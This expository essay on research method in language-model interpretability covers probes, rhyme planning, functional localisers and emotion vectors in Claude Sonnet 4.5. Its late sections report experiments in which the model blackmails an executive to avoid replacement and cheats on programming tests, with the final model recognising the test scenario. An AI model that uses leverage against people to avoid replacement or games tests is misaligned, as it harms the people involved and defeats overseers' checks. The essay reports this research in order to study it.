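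Some people who favour advance commitment also support exploration. Anne Scheel, who led the comparison of registered reports with ordinary psychology articles, also published *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* in 2021. She and her colleagues argue that psychologists often test a hypothesis before they have defined its concepts, checked their measures or worked out when the effect should occur. If the test then fails, nobody can tell whether the theory or the measure was at fault. B would have this problem if unit 17,203 scored zero, and would have to explore to find out why.

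Exploring first also makes statistical sense, because a guess about a single unit needs roughly a 10% chance of being right to beat a full scan, and few theories of how networks work can produce guesses that accurate.

### Two hypotheses that exploration corrected

Testing a precise hypothesis can also miss structure that the hypothesis doesn't describe. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. To test whether it represented the board anyway, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time, and probes with a hidden layer less than 2%. This suggested that the network encoded the board nonlinearly.

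In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues labelled each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes decoded the board almost perfectly.

Some arithmetic explains both results. Let *m* be +1 for a square that holds the current player's piece and −1 for one that holds the opponent's. Let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the piece is then *m* × *t*, where +1 means black. A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but cannot multiply them. Because the players take turns, *m* matches the colour only about half the time, so the two are almost uncorrelated. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is why the first team's nonlinear probes succeeded.

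The network has to predict moves for both players, and the labels "mine" and "yours" let it apply the same rules on every turn. "Black" and "white" are the obvious labels only for someone watching a game. Nanda and colleagues then tested the new labels by changing the activations along the "mine" and "yours" directions, and the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had a similar surprise in 2025, when they studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They expected it to improvise each line and look for a rhyme only at the end. They traced which active transcoder features influenced which others, without having to name the important features beforehand. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line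 break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

The result is more convincing because it contradicted what the researchers expected, so they had little reason to read plans into ambiguous features. The intervention also shows that the model used what they found. However, they saw such features in only about half of the poems they examined, all from one model. Two later studies, one by Ma and Rui and one by Hanna and Ameisen, started from the hypothesis that models plan and found that planning varied between models. The original researchers had found planning by exploring, and these more targeted studies began to establish where it occurs.

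### From a finding to a test

Suppose researcher A tries the 60 versions of the analysis and finds that unit 17,203 has a score of 0.36. A can turn this into a proper test in four steps:

1. A logs everything, including all 60 versions, the plots, any dropped prompts and any other networks examined. A fresh test needs no correction for these, but the log shows which prompts A has already seen and cannot use again.
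2. A freezes one claim, for example that the unit is more active at the last token when the model has to choose a line's last word before writing the line. A also fixes the threshold and says what result would refute the claim.
3. A predicts the result of something nobody has done yet, using new prompts, a new model or a new intervention.
4. A runs the test once and reports the result.

The choice in the third step determines which part of the claim A tests. New prompts of the same kind can rule out luck, and prompts with different wording can show whether the unit merely responds to a word. An intervention tests whether the model uses the unit. Testing the claim on a new model is harder, because unit numbers don't carry over from one network to another. Even in a second copy trained from a different random start, unit 17,203 would probably do something else. A therefore has to restate the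 claim so that it identifies the unit by a procedure instead of a number, such as "the unit that ranks first on these 200 prompts will score at least 0.20 on 200 others".

A also has to decide how many prompts to use. If the true correlation were 0.36, 95 prompts would give a 95% chance of a significant result. But A selected the unit for its high score, so the score is probably inflated. If the true correlation is 0.25, 95 prompts give only a 69% chance, and A needs about 200 for a 95% chance.

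*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) adopted a strict version of the fourth step. The study concerns small language models that repair faulty programs and does not examine the models' internal activity, but the rule would work equally well for a planning unit. In an earlier experiment, two unplanned comparisons gave striking results. Models solved more tasks when they started afresh than when they saw their own faulty code. When they did see that code, they solved more tasks if the prompt also listed tests it had failed. Each advantage was a net 18 tasks out of 290 (p ≤ 0.0025).

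Both results would have remained significant even after a correction for all ten possible comparisons, but İşcan treated them only as leads. Under the rule, a researcher may retest an unplanned finding only once, in a new registered test that excludes the data that suggested it. Both findings passed, again with a net advantage of 18 tasks.

The models generated new programs for this test, but for the same 290 tasks. The test therefore ruled out luck in the programs the models happened to write, but not the possibility that the tasks were unusual. This matters because, in a third comparison, a list of failed tests helped more than generic advice in the same format on the 290 tasks, but less in a small sample of 60 other tasks. For A, the equivalent mistake would be to rerun the same 200 prompts and treat the newly written verse as fresh data.

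The limit of one attempt prevents a researcher from running fresh tests until one succeeds, but it also means that a real effect can fail its only test. İşcan calculated that the two findings had a 72% and an 83% chance of passing if the effects were as large as they first appeared, but only 16% to 38% if they were half as large. He therefore decided beforehand that a nonsignificant result in the expected direction would count as "failed to confirm" rather than "refuted".

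Researchers can allow more than one attempt if they fix the number in advance. If A allowed two attempts, each with 200 new prompts, and passed a unit when either gave *p* below 0.025, an unrelated unit would still have less than a 5% chance of passing. A unit with a true correlation of 0.25 would have a 99% chance.

### Functional localisers

The brain regions that handle language are not in exactly the same place in everyone, so neuroscientists use a functional localiser, a short standard experiment that finds the relevant region in each person. They then test that region with different material.

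In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied this method to language models. They took 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words from brain research, all 12 words long, and recorded the activity of the units at the output of every block of layers. A model with 32 blocks and 4,096 units in each has 131,072 such units. They ran a t-test on every unit and kept the 1% that responded most strongly to sentences relative to made-up words, which is about 1,300 units in a model of that size.

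This step would select 1,300 units in any network of that size, so the evidence has to come from later tests. When tested on new material, the selected units responded most to sentences and least to scrambled made-up words. Their responses to scrambled real words and to sentences with made-up content words fell in between, as they do in the human language network. Randomly chosen units did not show this pattern.

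AlKhamissi and colleagues then ablated the selected units and compared the damage with the damage from ablating random sets of the same size. They repeated this for two other functions, using arithmetic to find units for general reasoning and stories to find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe.

| Function | Contrast that selected the units | Test after ablation | Models with the expected result |
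|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences and made-up words | Three sets of language tasks | 10 of 10 |
| General reasoning | Hard and easy arithmetic | 4,914 mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty | 3 of 10 |
| Theory of mind | Stories about false beliefs and misleading photographs | Questions about 620 short stories | 4 of 10 |

The language result is strong. Removing only 0.125% of the units caused a large drop in performance, while removing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. With 1% removed, one model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

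It is less clear that these units are specific to language. After the ablation, the models could no longer follow written instructions, so they failed at every task, whereas people with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. The random units were also not matched to the selected units for activity, which may explain some of the difference.

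The other two results are exploratory. The researchers identified the successful models, three for one result and four for the other, after seeing all ten, and some models would show the expected pattern by chance. Jamaa and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the first study, then tested the method on 16 models with three sets of tasks for each function. Neither the "belief" units nor the units selected with arithmetic mattered significantly more than random ones. On one set of mathematics questions, removing the units that responded least did more damage than removing those that responded most. Jamaa and colleagues also scored answers differently, so the second study was not an exact repetition, but it gives little reason to trust the earlier successes.

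The choice of localiser can decide the outcome. Tsvilodub and colleagues stated six main predictions about theory of mind and the understanding of implied meaning, and tested them with units selected by three different localisers. One localiser gave clearly positive estimates for the first four predictions, between 0.49 and 0.59. With each of the other two localisers, two of those four estimates were slightly below zero, with margins of error that included zero. A researcher who had used only the first localiser would have reported a much clearer result.

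Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of by how strongly they responded. They wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and used gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if a neuron's activation on one problem replaced its activation on the other. They then made that replacement for the top 0.1% of neurons and measured accuracy on other tasks. These are the average losses across six models, in percentage points:

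| Neurons selected for | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The neurons were selected on one task and tested on another, so the results do not depend on luck in the selection data. The language neurons also look far more specific than those in the earlier study, probably in part because the paired phrases are so similar. The model has to process English text for both "the key is" and "the keys are", so a neuron needed for text in general has a similar activation in both and drops out of the comparison. The contrast between sentences and made-up words does not remove such neurons.

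Social reasoning still gives the weakest result. It is better than what Jamaa and colleagues found, but the models were mostly larger and the tasks were different, so the selection method may not be the only reason for the improvement.

Localisers can also lead to discoveries. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues located the units that responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*). They found that different kinds of agreement, such as that between a subject and its verb, rely on shared units. Researchers could now test whether kinds of agreement that the study left out rely on the same units.

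### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Large studies of the most capable models usually mix exploration and confirmation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's leading models at the time. They don't claim that the model feels anything. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and averaged its activations over each emotion's stories. From each of these averages they subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave a direction, or "emotion vector", for each emotion. They also removed patterns that were common in neutral text.

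The study does not sort its findings into exploratory and confirmatory, but its account of each experiment usually shows whether an expectation came first.

| Finding | Where it came from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The vectors vary mainly in pleasantness and intensity | A known pattern in human emotion | Expected, but an easy test |
| Pleasant emotion vectors go with, and can increase, the model's preferences | A stated expectation | Confirmatory, except for the choice of the best examples |
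| "Surprised" is active when a user forgets an attachment | Reading the transcripts that ranked highest | Exploratory |
| "Desperate" makes blackmail more common and "calm" makes it rarer | A stated hypothesis, then steering | Largely confirmatory |
| Moderate anger increases blackmail more than extreme anger | Steering with other vectors | Exploratory |
| The model has a separate pattern for hidden emotions | A by-product of another search | Exploratory |

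The first finding is weak evidence of anything specific to this model. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that a simple analysis of the emotion words might produce the same arrangement.

To test preferences, they asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities and calculated a preference rating for each activity. The "blissful" vector's activity correlated with these ratings at 0.71 and the "hostile" vector's at −0.74. If the 64 activities were independent, the best of 171 unrelated vectors would typically reach about 0.35 by chance. But the activities came in eight categories, such as helpful and unsafe. If activities in the same category behaved alike, the 64 would provide little more information than eight, and the best unrelated vector could reach 0.7 or more by chance.

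The steering experiment provides better evidence. Adding the "blissful" vector to half the activities raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with its original correlation. This new intervention used the same activities, so it does not show that the result extends to other activities. The 35 vectors are also not independent tests, because many differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is.

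In the blackmail experiment, the model plays an assistant at a fictional company and learns from emails that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognised the scenario as a test too often. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it equally towards "calm" lowered it to zero. Steering away from "calm" had the opposite effect, raising the rate to 66%, so steering is unlikely to work simply by disrupting the model.

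The same two vectors also affected cheating on programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with the strongest push away from "desperate" to about 70% with the strongest push towards it. If the researchers chose these vectors because of the blackmail results, this is a good confirmatory test on a new behaviour, but the study does not report the order of their decisions.

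Both experiments show that the vector affects behaviour, but not that "desperate" is the right name for it. Stories about desperate people often involve deadlines and threats, and the vector also makes the word "urgent" more likely. A vector made from stories about people who are in a hurry but not distressed would help to separate desperation from urgency.

The findings about anger came from trying more vectors and reading the results. Blackmail was most common with a moderate push towards "angry". With a strong push, the model sometimes revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. This is a reasonable explanation for why blackmail was less common with a strong push, but the researchers formed it after reading the transcripts, so it needs its own test.

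The researchers checked one exploratory result especially carefully. They wanted to know whether the model continuously represents a character's emotional state, even when the character is talking about something else. They trained a probe to recognise 15 emotions in dialogues, including some in which the character concealed the emotion. On held-out dialogues, the probe was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. The held-out dialogues shared these quirks because they came from the same process, so only a different kind of text could expose the problem.

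An informal replication, *Gemotions*, repeated the blackmail experiment on the open model Gemma 4 31B. The blackmail rate was 86% without steering, 89% with desperation added, 91% with calm removed and 82% with calm added. All three changes are in the predicted direction, but that would happen by chance about one time in 12. Even with 100 runs per condition, the difference between 82% and 91% would not be significant at the 0.05 level. *Gemotions* therefore goes too far in claiming that this "demonstrates causal influence". The high starting rate also left little room for an increase. A better test would use a scenario in which the unsteered model blackmails about half the time. The prediction would be that the "desperate" vector raises the rate more than any of 100 random vectors of the same strength.
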